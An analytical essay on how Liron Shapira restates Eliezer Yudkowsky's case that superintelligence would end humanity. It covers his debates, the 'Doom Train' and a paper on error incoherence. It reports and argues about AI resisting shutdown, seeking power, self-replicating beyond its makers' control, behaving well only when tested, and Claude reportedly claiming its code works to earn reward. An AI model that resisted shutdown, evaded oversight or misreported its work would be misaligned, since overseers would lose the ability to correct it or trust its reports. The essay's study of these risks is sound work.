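# Liron Shapira's use of Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments about superintelligence and alignment

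## Who Liron Shapira is and what he takes from Yudkowsky

Liron Shapira is a software entrepreneur who hosts *Doom Debates*, an online show he started in mid-2024 about whether advanced AI will destroy humanity. In a December 2023 interview, which Shapira republished as *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, the host introduced him as chief executive of Relationship Hero, a counselling start-up, and as one of Twitter's most prominent advocates for AI safety. He had also spent several years arguing that blockchains have no sound use beyond cryptocurrency. According to Metacast's listing for the show, his guests in the first half of 2025 included the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and David Duvenaud, a former team lead at the AI company Anthropic. Shapira asks each guest for a "P(doom)", their subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss,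 and puts his own at about 50%.

Shapira says he is not an AI expert. He trained as a software engineer and has long been familiar with Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a July 2025 conversation with two fellow podcasters, he said he came across the blog Overcoming Bias as a student in 2007, when Yudkowsky was posting there every day. Yudkowsky's posts later moved to LessWrong. For the next fifteen years, Shapira assumed that the danger Yudkowsky described was decades away, but the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed his mind.

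Yudkowsky is a self-taught American researcher and essayist. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of its history MIRI worked on the theory of alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what its makers, or humanity, want it to. Its leaders came to think this research would not be ready in time. MIRI now calls for an international halt to building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly every mental task, including planning and research.

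### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky has published his case in many forms over two decades, and Shapira rarely presents it in the same order twice. Both men's versions depend mainly on five premises.

1. **There is large headroom above humans.** Headroom is the distance between human ability and the highest level of intelligence that is physically possible. Evolution produced the human brain under tight limits of energy and skull size, and nothing suggests that it stopped near the top.
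2. **Intelligence does not bring good values.** This is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
3. **Most goals give reasons to seek power.** An agent that wants to prove theorems and an agent that wants to make steel both do better with more resources, and both fail if someone switches them off or rewrites their aims. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gain resources, survive and keep its goal.
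4. **Alignment must work on the first critical try.** The phrase comes from Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. It refers to the first time anyone runs an AI able to overpower humanity, when a failure of alignment can no longer be corrected.
5. **Present methods will not achieve that.** Developers shape an AI mainly by gradient descent, which nudges a network's billions of internal numbers toward better scores, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that a grader marks as good. Both select for behaviour that scores well. Neither lets anyone read off what the finished system is aiming at.

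The conclusion is that if someone builds a superintelligence with present methods, humanity will lose control of it and die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, rather than Yudkowsky, named the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence in 2012.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If AI could not become much smarter than people, a hostile AI would be another clever adversary, which people have long experience of containing. If intelligence brought good values, a failed attempt at alignment would correct itself as the system became more capable. An AI whose goals gave it no reason to seek power might be useless or strange but not dangerous. The fourth premise, that there is only one try, rules out the usual way of making engineering safe, as when investigators find the cause of an aircraft crash and the next design is improved. One try would still be enough if the methods were good,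 so the argument also needs the fifth premise.

The second premise is a claim about what is possible, and by itself it gives no reason to expect that any particular AI will have bad goals. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a debate with Liam Robins, then a mathematics student at George Washington University, Shapira distinguished a weak orthogonality thesis, that highly intelligent and amoral algorithms exist, from a strong one about how likely developers are to end up with such an algorithm. The case for doom depends on that likelihood, and most of the support for it has to come from the fifth premise.

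The first premise, by contrast, must include more than its wording suggests, because a large space above human intelligence matters only if an AI can reach it and turn thinking into power over the physical world. In *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, an early 2026 debate with the political streamer Steven Bonnell, Shapira called the claim that AI could be vastly more powerful than human brains "load-bearing". He then split the case into two questions, whether AIs can doom humanity and whether they will. He gave two examples of how they could: hacking at a scale no intelligence service could match, and persuasion by a master manipulator working on everyone individually. Bonnell quickly accepted both examples. Most of the dispute, in this debate and elsewhere, is over whether AIs will doom humanity.

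Shapira explains the last two premises with an analogy he credits to Yudkowsky. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, an interview from mid-2026, he compared training an AI to setting an exam. The developers keep adding questions, and the AI learns how to get a high score. At some point it becomes more powerful than the developers. It then meets a situation the exam didn't cover and acts in a way they dislike, and they can no longer correct it by adding a question. Shapira said he expects roughly this to happen.

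### The thesis of the book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, state the conclusion most bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that if any company or group, anywhere, builds a superintelligence using anything remotely like current techniques and the current understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. The title and many summaries of the book leave out the condition about techniques and understanding. That condition matters because it allows that people who understand far more than anyone does now could one day build a safe superintelligence. It is also why Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a halt, which would give that understanding time to develop.

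In his 2026 paraphrase, Shapira keeps the condition, saying that if people build superintelligence "using the technology we have" and the training and alignment techniques known today, "we will get an AI that kills everybody". The interviewer, Peter Clarke, had asked whether it matters who builds it. Shapira answered that in today's world it does not, unless the builder somehow understands better than the rest of humanity how to make an AI do what people want.

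The book's prediction is slightly broader than Shapira's version. "Anything remotely like" current techniques also covers their descendants, so the prediction would still apply to a laboratory that moderately improved its training. Shapira's wording, read strictly, covers only the techniques people know of today. It is close for a spoken paraphrase, though, and nothing else he said in the interview suggests that he meant the narrower claim. In October 2025, a month after the book was published, he had defended its position on journalist Robert Wright's show.

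### How far he says he agrees

Shapira openly acknowledges Yudkowsky's influence. In December 2023 he said of the core argument, "I do pretty much buy it all." Asked for any concrete disagreement with Yudkowsky, he said he was not sure he had one, then named two peripheral ones: an old article in which Yudkowsky advised against using probabilities in some circumstances, and Yudkowsky's confidence that dogs are not conscious. When Clarke asked him two and a half years later whether he ever disagrees with Yudkowsky, Shapira replied that he agrees with him "on just about everything of import".

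When the economist Robin Hanson came on *Doom Debates*, Shapira set out to "substitute in for the Eliezer position". Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated on Overcoming Bias in 2008 how suddenly AI would overtake humanity. Shapira rehearsed by arguing Hanson's side against another opponent. The show's notes, as copied in My Podcast Data's listing, also recommend Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* as a comprehensive list of reasons why superintelligence is unlikely to go well.

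Some of this agreement is deference. In the 2023 interview, Shapira said he had questioned Yudkowsky several times on points he did not follow, such as when exactly training on human feedback stops working, and had always received good answers. He compared his grasp of the subject to an undergraduate's and expected further learning to move him toward Yudkowsky more often than away. His agreement is therefore only weak independent evidence for the five premises.

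In 2026 Shapira gave another reason for trusting Yudkowsky, which was that Yudkowsky had worried about AI doom early. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, came to put substantial odds on doom some two decades after Yudkowsky did, and Shapira counts this as validation. It is some evidence for Yudkowsky's judgment, since few people in 2005 thought the question worth asking. But Hinton's worry supports the general conclusion that the danger is serious, and someone can accept that conclusion while rejecting more specific claims, such as that there will be only one try at aligning superintelligence.

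Shapira's own contribution has been to put Yudkowsky's premises to a long series of economists, engineers and AI researchers and record where each one objects. Most of them reject at least one premise.

### The Doom Train

He does this with the "Doom Train", on which a listener rides toward a high P(doom) and each stop is a claim that would justify getting off. Robins met Shapira at a live version of this exercise in June 2025 and wrote up his own answers. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) explained that anyone who rejects the doom argument must agree with at least one of the claims.

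Shapira has given different counts of the stops. He said he had 11 when he took Robins through them one at a time, and Robins also lists 11. The title of a June 2025 episode, as listed by Metacast, gives the number as 83. That episode's chapters begin with the same claims in the same order, so the 83 most likely counts the separate arguments under each heading. The table matches the 11 stops to the five premises and shows the probability Robins first gave each claim.

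| Stop | Premise it tests | Robins's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is not coming soon | None | 15% |
| 2. AI cannot go far beyond human intelligence | Headroom | 1% |
| 3. AI will not be a physical threat | Headroom | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | Orthogonality | 30% |
| 5. The development process is safe | First critical try | 20% |
| 6. Capabilities will rise at a manageable pace | First critical try | Merged with stop 5 |
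| 7. AI will not try to conquer the universe | Instrumental convergence | 50% |
| 8. Superalignment is tractable | Present methods | 20% |
| 9. Solving superalignment brings peace | None | 80% |
| 10. Unaligned superintelligence will spare humanity | Orthogonality and instrumental convergence | 1% |
| 11. AI doomerism is bad epistemology | None | True, but mostly irrelevant |

AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that outperforms people at all significant mental tasks, and superalignment is the alignment of a superintelligence.

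Three of the stops do not test any of the five premises. The premises concern what happens if someone builds a superintelligence, not when, but some of Shapira's best-known guests get off over timing. Shapira's example is Hanson, who can imagine another century without superintelligence and has watched earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI collapse. Such a guest could accept everything in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and still see no emergency. The ninth stop, which concerns a world where alignment has succeeded, also lies outside the shared argument. It was prominent again in June 2026, when Shapira defended three claims before a live audience: that godlike superintelligence is coming soon, that the first ones will not be aligned, and that the outcome would be lethal even with aligned ones.

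No stop on the list directly denies the fourth premise, the first critical try, by claiming that people will be able to correct a failure after it happens. Robins filled this gap by rewording the fifth stop, whose meaning he found unclear, as the claim that if a misaligned AGI emerges, humans will identify it and stop it from taking over. He gave that claim a 20% probability. Shapira called the figure a little optimistic but not crazy, which is a notable concession on a point that Yudkowsky treats as central.

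Shapira has said that the train's structure is really a lattice, rather than a straight line on which one exit is enough to escape. At the eighth and ninth stops, for example, a person who thinks superalignment is tractable can escape the argument only by also believing that aligned superintelligences will leave the world at peace. A listener also cannot simply multiply the chances of staying aboard at every stop, because the stops are not independent events, as Shapira warned Robins. Someone who expects slow progress will usually also think that developers have time to make their process safe and to solve alignment, so multiplying would count that one opinion three times.

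Robins's ride best shows what the format can do. Before it, he had lowered his figure for the seventh stop from 50% to 25% because of Anthropic's experiments on misaligned behaviour in AI agents. During it, he lowered his figure for the fourth from 30% to between 15% and 20% in response to Shapira's example of intelligent psychopaths. The stops together gave him a P(doom) of 38%, but his stated figure was 3% because he then applied three considerations from outside the argument: past predictions of doom have failed, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) expect humanity to be fine, and AI insiders and government officials do not seem worried. These cut his odds about twentyfold, from roughly 3:5 to 1:32. Shapira pressed him on the third, and he finished at 8%. The two men therefore disagreed most about how far to trust a chain of reasoning about an unprecedented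 event, which none of the five premises addresses.

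## How far intelligence can go and what it would be used for

Shapira focuses on what intelligence does and avoids arguing about what it is. In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, his early 2026 appearance at the journalist Claire Berlinski's online symposium, he asked why people keep tigers in zoos when tigers are faster and stronger, and answered "outcome steering". A human can start from a result, such as a shelter or a won game of chess, and work backwards to the actions that produce it. Chess programs already do this better than people at chess, and Shapira expects machines to do it better in the physical world too. He wants people to look at the work an AI does and ignore its mechanism, as they might think of an engine as something that turns fuel into motion. He calls the study of what any highly intelligent system will do, however it is built, "intellidynamics".

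Yudkowsky and Soares start from a similar idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they describe intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. Shapira's version treats prediction as part of steering. That can mislead, because a language model may predict text very well while steering very little.

One of Berlinski's guests objected that a naked human in a tiger's cage would not survive long, and that human power comes from thousands of years of cooperation. The objection weakens the comparison between one brain and another, but it gives little reason to worry less about AI, because copies of an AI could also cooperate.

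### Headroom

Shapira's argument that intelligence can go far beyond the human level begins with two ideal agents. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined the first, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its surroundings and discards those that contradict what it has observed. It gives each remaining program of length *n* bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so that simpler hypotheses count for more, and then picks the action with the highest expected reward. The second, the "outcome pump" from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, is an imaginary time machine that resets the world until a chosen result occurs. In his December 2023 interview, Shapira described it as a perfect map from goals to actions and said such ideals were "light years beyond" what people can do.

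Nobody can build either ideal. No computer of any size could run AIXI exactly, because calculating its weights means solving problems that Alan Turing proved unsolvable. The ideals show that humans are below the logical limit of intelligence, but AIXI doesn't measure headroom, which is the distance between humans and what is physically possible.

In an April 2026 *Live Q&A*, Shapira named two limits on intelligence. The first is Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The second is the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If they can't, as most experts believe, some searches will stay out of reach for any intelligence. Shapira therefore expects some encryption to hold against a superintelligence, which would have to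 trick a person into giving up the key, as thieves already do. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, from 2026, he also allowed that a superintelligence might be unable to forecast the weather more than a month ahead, but conjectured, without offering a mechanism, that it could push the weather into a more predictable state.

Shapira's physical evidence comes from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Evolution built it from living cells using little genetic information, and human intelligence came only a few evolutionary steps after the other apes. He says there is a lot of evidence that human heads would have kept growing if larger ones had been easier to feed and to fit through the birth canal. He also says a good teacher could have explained relativity to someone in 1800, which suggests to him that humans were slow to discover it.

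In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues for the same claim using the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that passed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. AlphaZero is better evidence than the brain for how quickly a machine can overtake people, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

### From a high ceiling to an easy climb

Intelligence far above the human level could be possible and still be hard to reach. When Theo Jaffee pressed him on this in a 2023 interview, Shapira said the path was "probably pretty straightforward", because the algorithms behind intelligence are not that complicated. The small size of the genome supports the claim that those algorithms are short. It is much weaker evidence about how hard they are to find, since a safe's combination can be short and still take years to guess.

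Shapira's better argument, from his debate with Lumpenspace, is that evolution worked by blind trial and error over generations, while AI engineers get feedback quickly and plan ahead. Lumpenspace, a pseudonymous writer who welcomes superintelligence, replied that no one had planned the most surprising abilities of language models. That counts against the engineers' foresight, but it hardly suggests that greater intelligence is difficult to reach.

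At LessOnline, a June 2026 conference, Shapira (2026) debated challengers from the audience. One of them, Igor, raised two objections. In one, he compared intelligence to the smoothness of a polished ball and suggested that humans might already be close to perfectly smooth, with only a few grades left above them. Shapira answered only the other objection, which was about power.

Shapira has dealt elsewhere with a similar idea, the physicist David Deutsch's view that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. Shapira accepts that humans crossed an important threshold that rats did not, but denies that it was the last one that matters. He said that with pencil and paper he could follow rules for reasoning about five-dimensional shapes, but that he would be carrying out a smarter algorithm without being smart himself. This seems right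 up to a point. Even if two minds can understand the same things in principle, one may need a century for what the other does in an hour.

Berlinski suggested that intelligence might have an upper bound, perhaps an IQ of 250. Shapira replied that AIs at that level would still be faster than people and outnumber them, and that whoever controlled them would have the equivalent of something like ten US militaries. If so, the case for doom can hold even if the limit on intelligence is much closer to human level than he usually claims.

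Igor's polished ball analogy fits badly with chess and Go, where programs play far better than the best humans. But a program gets immediate feedback on whether it has won a game, while a plan to take over a country can't be tested as quickly or easily.

Igor had earlier objected that training a godlike AI might take more power than the Earth has available. Shapira replied that the brain uses only 20 watts and predicted that AI would become more efficient than brains, as solar panels are more efficient than leaves at capturing sunlight. But 20 watts is the power needed to run a brain, and Igor had asked about training. Twenty years of learning at 20 watts takes about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's electricity for a European household. That favours Shapira, unless evolution also counts as training, in which case the total energy is enormous. Either way, the brain shows that efficient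 learning is possible, but not when engineers will achieve it.

Another challenger doubted that companies could build enough computing infrastructure for godlike AI within ten years, but was less sure about twenty. Shapira claimed no special insight into dates. In 2023 he had said that if progress required data centres a thousand or a million times larger, he would accept that humanity was safe for a couple of decades. He treats hardware as affecting when godlike AI arrives, and the objection doesn't address how intelligent AI could eventually become.

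### Orthogonality

Yudkowsky states the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which minds could exist. In his entry on it for Arbital, a reference site, he imagines aliens who offer humanity a fortune for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and an agent that simply wanted paperclips could do the same reasoning. Like Shapira in the Robins debate, Yudkowsky separates this claim from the question of which minds AI projects are likely to produce.

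Shapira made a similar argument at LessOnline, after Peter Clarke told him that a superintelligence would value life more than people do because caring about life grows with intelligence. Shapira replied by describing a procedure in which an AI compares the present state of the universe with a target state and looks for actions that close the gap. The procedure works equally well if the target is a world without humans, so anyone who can build a machine that reaches good states can also point it at bad ones.

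He had developed the idea in a December 2023 essay, *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*. A "goal-complete" AI takes any goal as input and returns actions that steer the future toward it, much as a general-purpose computer runs any program. A commenter objected that, by the "no free lunch" theorems, every method of optimisation does equally badly when averaged over all possible goals. Most of those goals are arbitrary arrangements of atoms that nobody would want. Shapira answered that humans still do far better than chance on a very broad range of goals. This meets the objection but makes the idea less rigorous, since "any goal" now means any goal someone might plausibly state. That is still enough for orthogonality, because killing everyone is a goal that someone could easily state.

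Lumpenspace denied that such a machine could exist. Shapira described a "goal engine" that he had told to make tiny paperclips, and asked when it would get bored, given that he had not programmed boredom into it. Lumpenspace replied that minds use intelligence partly to examine and revise their own goals, so nothing could have godlike abilities and still pursue goals as simple as an insect's. His evidence was that goals grow more varied as animals get smarter, from ants to people. Shapira's counterexample was Jiro Ono, an intelligent Tokyo chef devoted to perfecting sushi. Shapira conceded some correlation between intelligence and the choice of worthwhile goals, but not one strong enough to rely on for everyone's safety. His assessment is fair, because a trend among animals shaped by one evolutionary process is a poor guide to machines that people train in other ways.

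Shapira then asked Lumpenspace to imagine many AIs in competition, some of which put everything into survival and reproduction, and asked whether those wouldn't win. An AI that cares only about reproducing makes a vivid case for orthogonality, because viruses already reproduce without caring about anything, and nothing obvious prevents a clever system from having the same single aim. This shows that such a mind is possible, but to show that it is likely, Shapira would also have to show that developers will produce it by accident or on purpose, that nobody will stop it early, and that it will beat rivals with other aims. Lumpenspace disputed that it would beat its rivals, since he expects the winners to put everything into intelligence. Ishan, a LessOnline challenger, disputed that developers would produce it, pointing out that an untrained network has no inclination either to kill people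 or to save them. Shapira responded that the world tends toward self-replicating AI, which is a separate claim about competition.

Berlinski raised the possibility, without endorsing it, that moral values are real in the way some philosophers think numbers are, so that any sufficiently intelligent being could discover them. Shapira did not respond to this. Shortly before, when another guest asked whether greater intelligence might make an AI less malign, he had said that human societies became kinder because cooperation is useful. Even a dictator has to sleep and needs allies, while a single AI that controlled all the world's computers would need nobody. This explains why the history of human kindness might not carry over to AI, but it doesn't address moral realism. To answer that, he needs the point that a mind can know what is right and not care, which his example of intelligent psychopaths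 illustrates. A moral realist would then have to show that moral knowledge motivates every possible mind to act on it, and Berlinski said she knew of no evidence even for the weaker claim that moral values are real and discoverable.

### Two pictures of a goal

Shapira and Yudkowsky have given different accounts of how an AI comes to have its goal, and the accounts lead to different disasters.

In December 2023, Shapira said that the machinery for achieving goals is large but "the goal specification is compact", perhaps a few sentences of English. Changing those few sentences could therefore make a helpful chatbot destroy the world, once it was capable enough. He compared such systems to the nuclear bombs that air forces used to fly around, each with a handful of safety catches to prevent an explosion.

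Yudkowsky denies that developers have a way to write those sentences into an AI. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that training an AI hard on an exact objective does not produce an AI that keeps pursuing that objective in new conditions, and that no one knows how to use training to direct a system's inner aims toward a chosen thing in the world. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in their book with evolution, which rewarded human ancestors for eating energy-rich food. Their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener that gives the body almost no energy.

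If goals are compact, the AI does as it is told, and disaster comes from a bad instruction, perhaps from a thief, a fanatic or a careless owner. A company could reduce the danger by guarding access to the system and screening requests. If developers cannot install goals at all, even the most careful company ends up with an AI whose goals nobody chose, and guarding access does not help. The warning sign in the first case would be a model faithfully carrying out harmful requests. In the second, it would be a model that had behaved well departing from its instructions once its circumstances changed.

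The Yudkowsky essay from which Shapira took the outcome pump complicates the idea that an AI's goals can be stated briefly. In it, Yudkowsky imagines someone using the pump to get their mother out of a burning building. The pump blows up the building, which throws her clear. Yudkowsky concluded that no short wish is safe, because the wisher cares about too many things to list. This means a good goal can't be stated briefly, even though a terrible one can. Shapira is right that one reversed sign could ruin a system that already contained a full description of human values, but a few sentences wouldn't be enough to put that description into a system that lacked it.

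Shapira does not hold the compact picture consistently. Later in the same interview, he warned against assuming that nice training text makes a nice AI. Evolution was cutthroat, he said, yet it produced people who donate kidneys. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's view. Both pictures could be true of one system, which might follow its users' instructions in ordinary conditions while having other underlying aims. The difference still matters when people weigh evidence, because a chatbot that reliably follows instructions fits the compact picture perfectly but is mildly surprising if training cannot install goals.

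In a dialogue with Ngo, an AI researcher, Yudkowsky said that people who expect alignment to be easy often have a particular procedure in mind but miss that one of its steps is very hard. "Give it the right goal" looks like such a step, and the compact picture skips over it.

### Instrumental convergence

Shapira's standard example of instrumental convergence is a request to make money. In 2023, GPT-4 could not write a script that would set up a website, earn money from it and send the proceeds to the user. Shapira imagined a later model that could. An honest website would earn something, but a program that launched an autonomous agent, improved itself, spread to other people's computers and held some of them for ransom would earn more. The user mentioned none of this, but Shapira said such ideas are "logically connected" to the request, so a good enough problem-solver will find them.

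The example assumes that the AI wants as much money as possible and ignores the limits that any human assistant would take for granted. MIRI has tried to show that even modest goals cause trouble. In a 2017 talk that MIRI published as *Ensuring Smarter-than-Human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares used the example of the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, whose only goal is a full cauldron. The broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, so it keeps pouring to raise the probability a little, and it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without actively trying to get itself shut down.

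In March 2026 a caller named EJJ raised the practical objection with Shapira in *Liron's 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC's Datacenter Ban*. A sensible robot sent to fetch a Starbucks coffee would cross the road rather than take over the world and ban cars to avoid being run over, because taking over the world is slow, takes many resources and is likely to fail. Soares's broom pours forever because its goal includes no penalty for effort, whereas EJJ's robot has such a penalty, as do most real plans.

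Shapira conceded that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does what he asks on his website without first trying to make all the money in the world. He called this an update and said that current tools had done better than he had feared. They still sometimes overreach, for example by deleting things he wanted to keep. In 2023 he had said that GPT-4 was not yet dangerous precisely because it failed to build a money-making website. He had also allowed for a middle period in which an AI could earn a little money without being a threat, so Claude Code's good behaviour does not refute him, but it does show that this period can include far more useful work than his example suggested.

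Shapira gave two reasons to stay worried. He expects a new generation of AI, trained more heavily on results, to look for shortcuts as game-playing programs do. He also argued that one unrestrained AI would be enough, because it could copy and improve itself. A nuclear explosion ends when the fuel runs out, but he sees no comparable limit on AI short of the edge of the visible universe. This second reason differs from instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals lead a capable agent toward power, because it requires only one exception among many well-behaved systems. EJJ answered that self-improving AIs are limited by their tendency to overfit to whatever measure they are improving on.

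### Evidence from current AI systems

If AIs do not pursue any goal steadily, they may not seek power steadily either. A guest at Berlinski's symposium raised this possibility, citing an Anthropic paper from that month. The guest said the paper found that misaligned AI would break down into "harmless slop" and resemble an industrial accident more than an evil agent. This description matches *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, January 2026). Shapira said he was furious that Anthropic would publish the paper.

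The researchers generally gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same on every attempt, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 when a model always makes the same mistake and 1 when its mistakes follow no pattern.

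The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became, even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward a mathematical optimum. As the networks grew, they learned the right target faster than they learned to approach it steadily.

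These results concern shares of error, so incoherence can rise even when both kinds of error fall. If a larger model cuts its squared bias from 30 to 4 and its variance from 10 to 6, its incoherence rises from 25% to 60%. The tasks also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues warn that where developers train for the wrong objective, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve, and that is the case Yudkowsky and Shapira worry about most.

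Shapira objected that incoherence is easy to avoid, because developers will not pay for an AI that behaves like a hot mess. The paper partly supports him, since averaging several answers from one model reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. But it also notes that an agent acting in the world usually can't undo its actions and try again. Shapira's charge that the paper discredits Anthropic's safety research goes too far. The guest's word "harmless" did too, because industrial accidents kill people.

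## Why alignment has to work on the first critical try

Yudkowsky's fourth premise, the first critical try, is narrower than the claim that people can learn nothing from weaker AIs, though critics sometimes read it that way.

### The premise as Yudkowsky states it

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that developers need to get alignment right on the first critical try, when they first run an AI at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, where an unaligned system kills everyone. He acknowledged that they can gather all sorts of information beforehand by running as many trials as they like on weaker systems, but argued that those trials will not have sampled the conditions of the first dangerous run.

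In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the history of AI at the point when an AI first has a realistic option of killing everyone. Developers have to align AI before that point, and the alignment has to hold afterward. The supplement compares this to testing whether a colleague called Bob would be a safe dictator by giving him mock powers over a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so his good conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick a weak AI into believing it had a chance to seize power, but they would learn only how an AI weak enough to be fooled behaves when its options are fake.

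Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, defends the premise with cases from engineering and war. In 1982 NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update meant to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. A decade later NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space. Tests on Earth had not reproduced those conditions. France spent years fortifying its borders with the Maginot Line, but in 1940 Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, where the French expected any advance to be slow. The German army arrived one battalion after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences in between.

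These cases show that earlier experience, careful testing and gradual change do not guarantee a second chance. They are weaker evidence about how likely the first attempt is to fail. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that more diligence before launch could have prevented the Viking error. Another wrote that the real disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker AIs will apply to stronger ones, and that no argument in the post settles this. That seems right. The premise explains why a failure would be final, but showing that failure is likely requires a separate argument.

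A third commenter asked whether an AI's takeover attempt would also be a first try, and so likely to fail. It would be a first try, but both sides in a war are also trying their plans for the first time, and one side usually wins. Even if the takeover failed, the danger might remain, since someone could build another such AI.

For the same reason, surviving the first critical try might not be enough. Suppose that the *n*th dangerous system causes a catastrophe with probability pₙ, independently of the others. The chance of surviving all of them is

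(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If successive systems carry risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving nine of them, and the chance keeps falling toward zero. If the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance levels off at one half. As another commenter noted, the risk has to fall quickly to keep the chance of survival from approaching zero. It might, because the risks are not really independent and one aligned superintelligence could help people control the next. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wants the first aligned system to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one.

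### Shapira's exam

Shapira's comparison of training to an exam depends on the claims that an AI can score well without caring about what its developers want, and that by the time they find out, it is too late to test it again. To illustrate the first claim at LessOnline, he described a student who gets an A without learning the subject, by noticing that some of the answer choices are logically inconsistent and seeing others reflected in a mirror. In *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, an October 2023 debate, he gave a different reason for the same worry. A future model might produce a DNA sequence for a person to approve, and the person, unable to judge it, would approve something deadly because it looked harmless. The person's inability to judge the sequence would cause this failure even if the AI were not trying to deceive anyone.

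A test is also less informative if the AI can recognise it, because an AI that behaves well only when tested could get the same score as one that always behaves well. Watching AIs in ordinary use helps, as long as they can't tell that anyone is checking. Even then, people would be observing systems that can't yet overpower them.

Shapira has also compared the first superintelligence to a first rocket that has to fly without any earlier launches to learn from. Rocket engineers blew up many rockets before they built a reliable one, and they could keep trying because they were not on board.

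In the 2023 debate, Shapira rejected the idea that it would be safer to stop just short of superintelligence, because he thinks AIs that search for actions to achieve any given goal form a "basin of attraction". Once developers come near it, each further step makes their systems more useful, so they will be tempted to take it. One person in a basement could also make the last change to an openly available model. This argument depends on what people will do with an almost-dangerous AI, so it would not apply if they could keep such a system locked up.

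Shapira keeps MIRI's points that training methods are opaque, that an AI can do well on tests without having good aims, and that there would be no chance to correct a mistake. He mostly leaves out the engineering arguments. Yudkowsky argues that NASA loses probes even though it knows the relevant physics almost exactly, while AI developers understand their systems so poorly that he compares them to medieval alchemists. He also argues that a mechanism for correcting errors can itself break, as Viking's did. Both arguments would apply even to an AI that had never cheated. Without them, Shapira's argument sounds as though better tests might solve the problem.

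### Blank networks and teams of agents

Ishan, the LessOnline challenger who said that untrained networks have no hostile goals, also offered an explanation for the faults people find in Anthropic's Claude models. He said that Claude lies about having written good code because its developers accidentally trained it to, not because it is hiding a secret aim. Shapira declined to psychoanalyse today's Claude and moved to his prediction that self-replicating AI would spread as life once did.

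A better reply would have been that an AI that learns to claim its code works, because the claim earns reward, is like a student cheating on a test. The exam argument requires only a difference between what scores well and what people want, not hostility at the start of training. Ishan's example does count against the further idea that a cheating model is waiting for a chance to rebel. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the related point that people get only one try if failed alignment produces a scheming AI that wants power, but may survive the failure and learn from it if the AI games its rewards or generalises clumsily.

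The next challenger, Slava, denied that AI would remain a black box. He said that much recent progress had come from the software around the models and from teams of agents working together, and that weaker agents could read and check the messages within a team. Shapira agreed that a large modular organisation would be inspectable by default. But he worried that a well-meaning company might release an AI that then starts to copy itself, as some computer viruses have spread further than their creators intended. Such an AI, he argued, would have no reason to keep the inspectable structure its makers gave it.

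This is a significant concession, because if the runaway AI starts inside an inspected team, the inspectors have some chance of catching it early. Shapira gave no reason to think they would miss it. But Slava's proposal also has a gap, because the messages between agents may not show everything that led the agents to write them.

### The discontinuity

In mid-2026 Shapira accepted that current AIs are aligned with people "for the most part". He said they are helpful on balance 99.99% of the time and don't seem to be rebelling. The exam argument gives him some reason to discount this, since a system that had only learned to pass would also behave well. But people now use these models in a huge range of situations that nobody wrote into the training, and good behaviour there is evidence that it generalises. Shapira needs another claim to set that evidence aside, and his argument depends on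 that claim more than on any other step.

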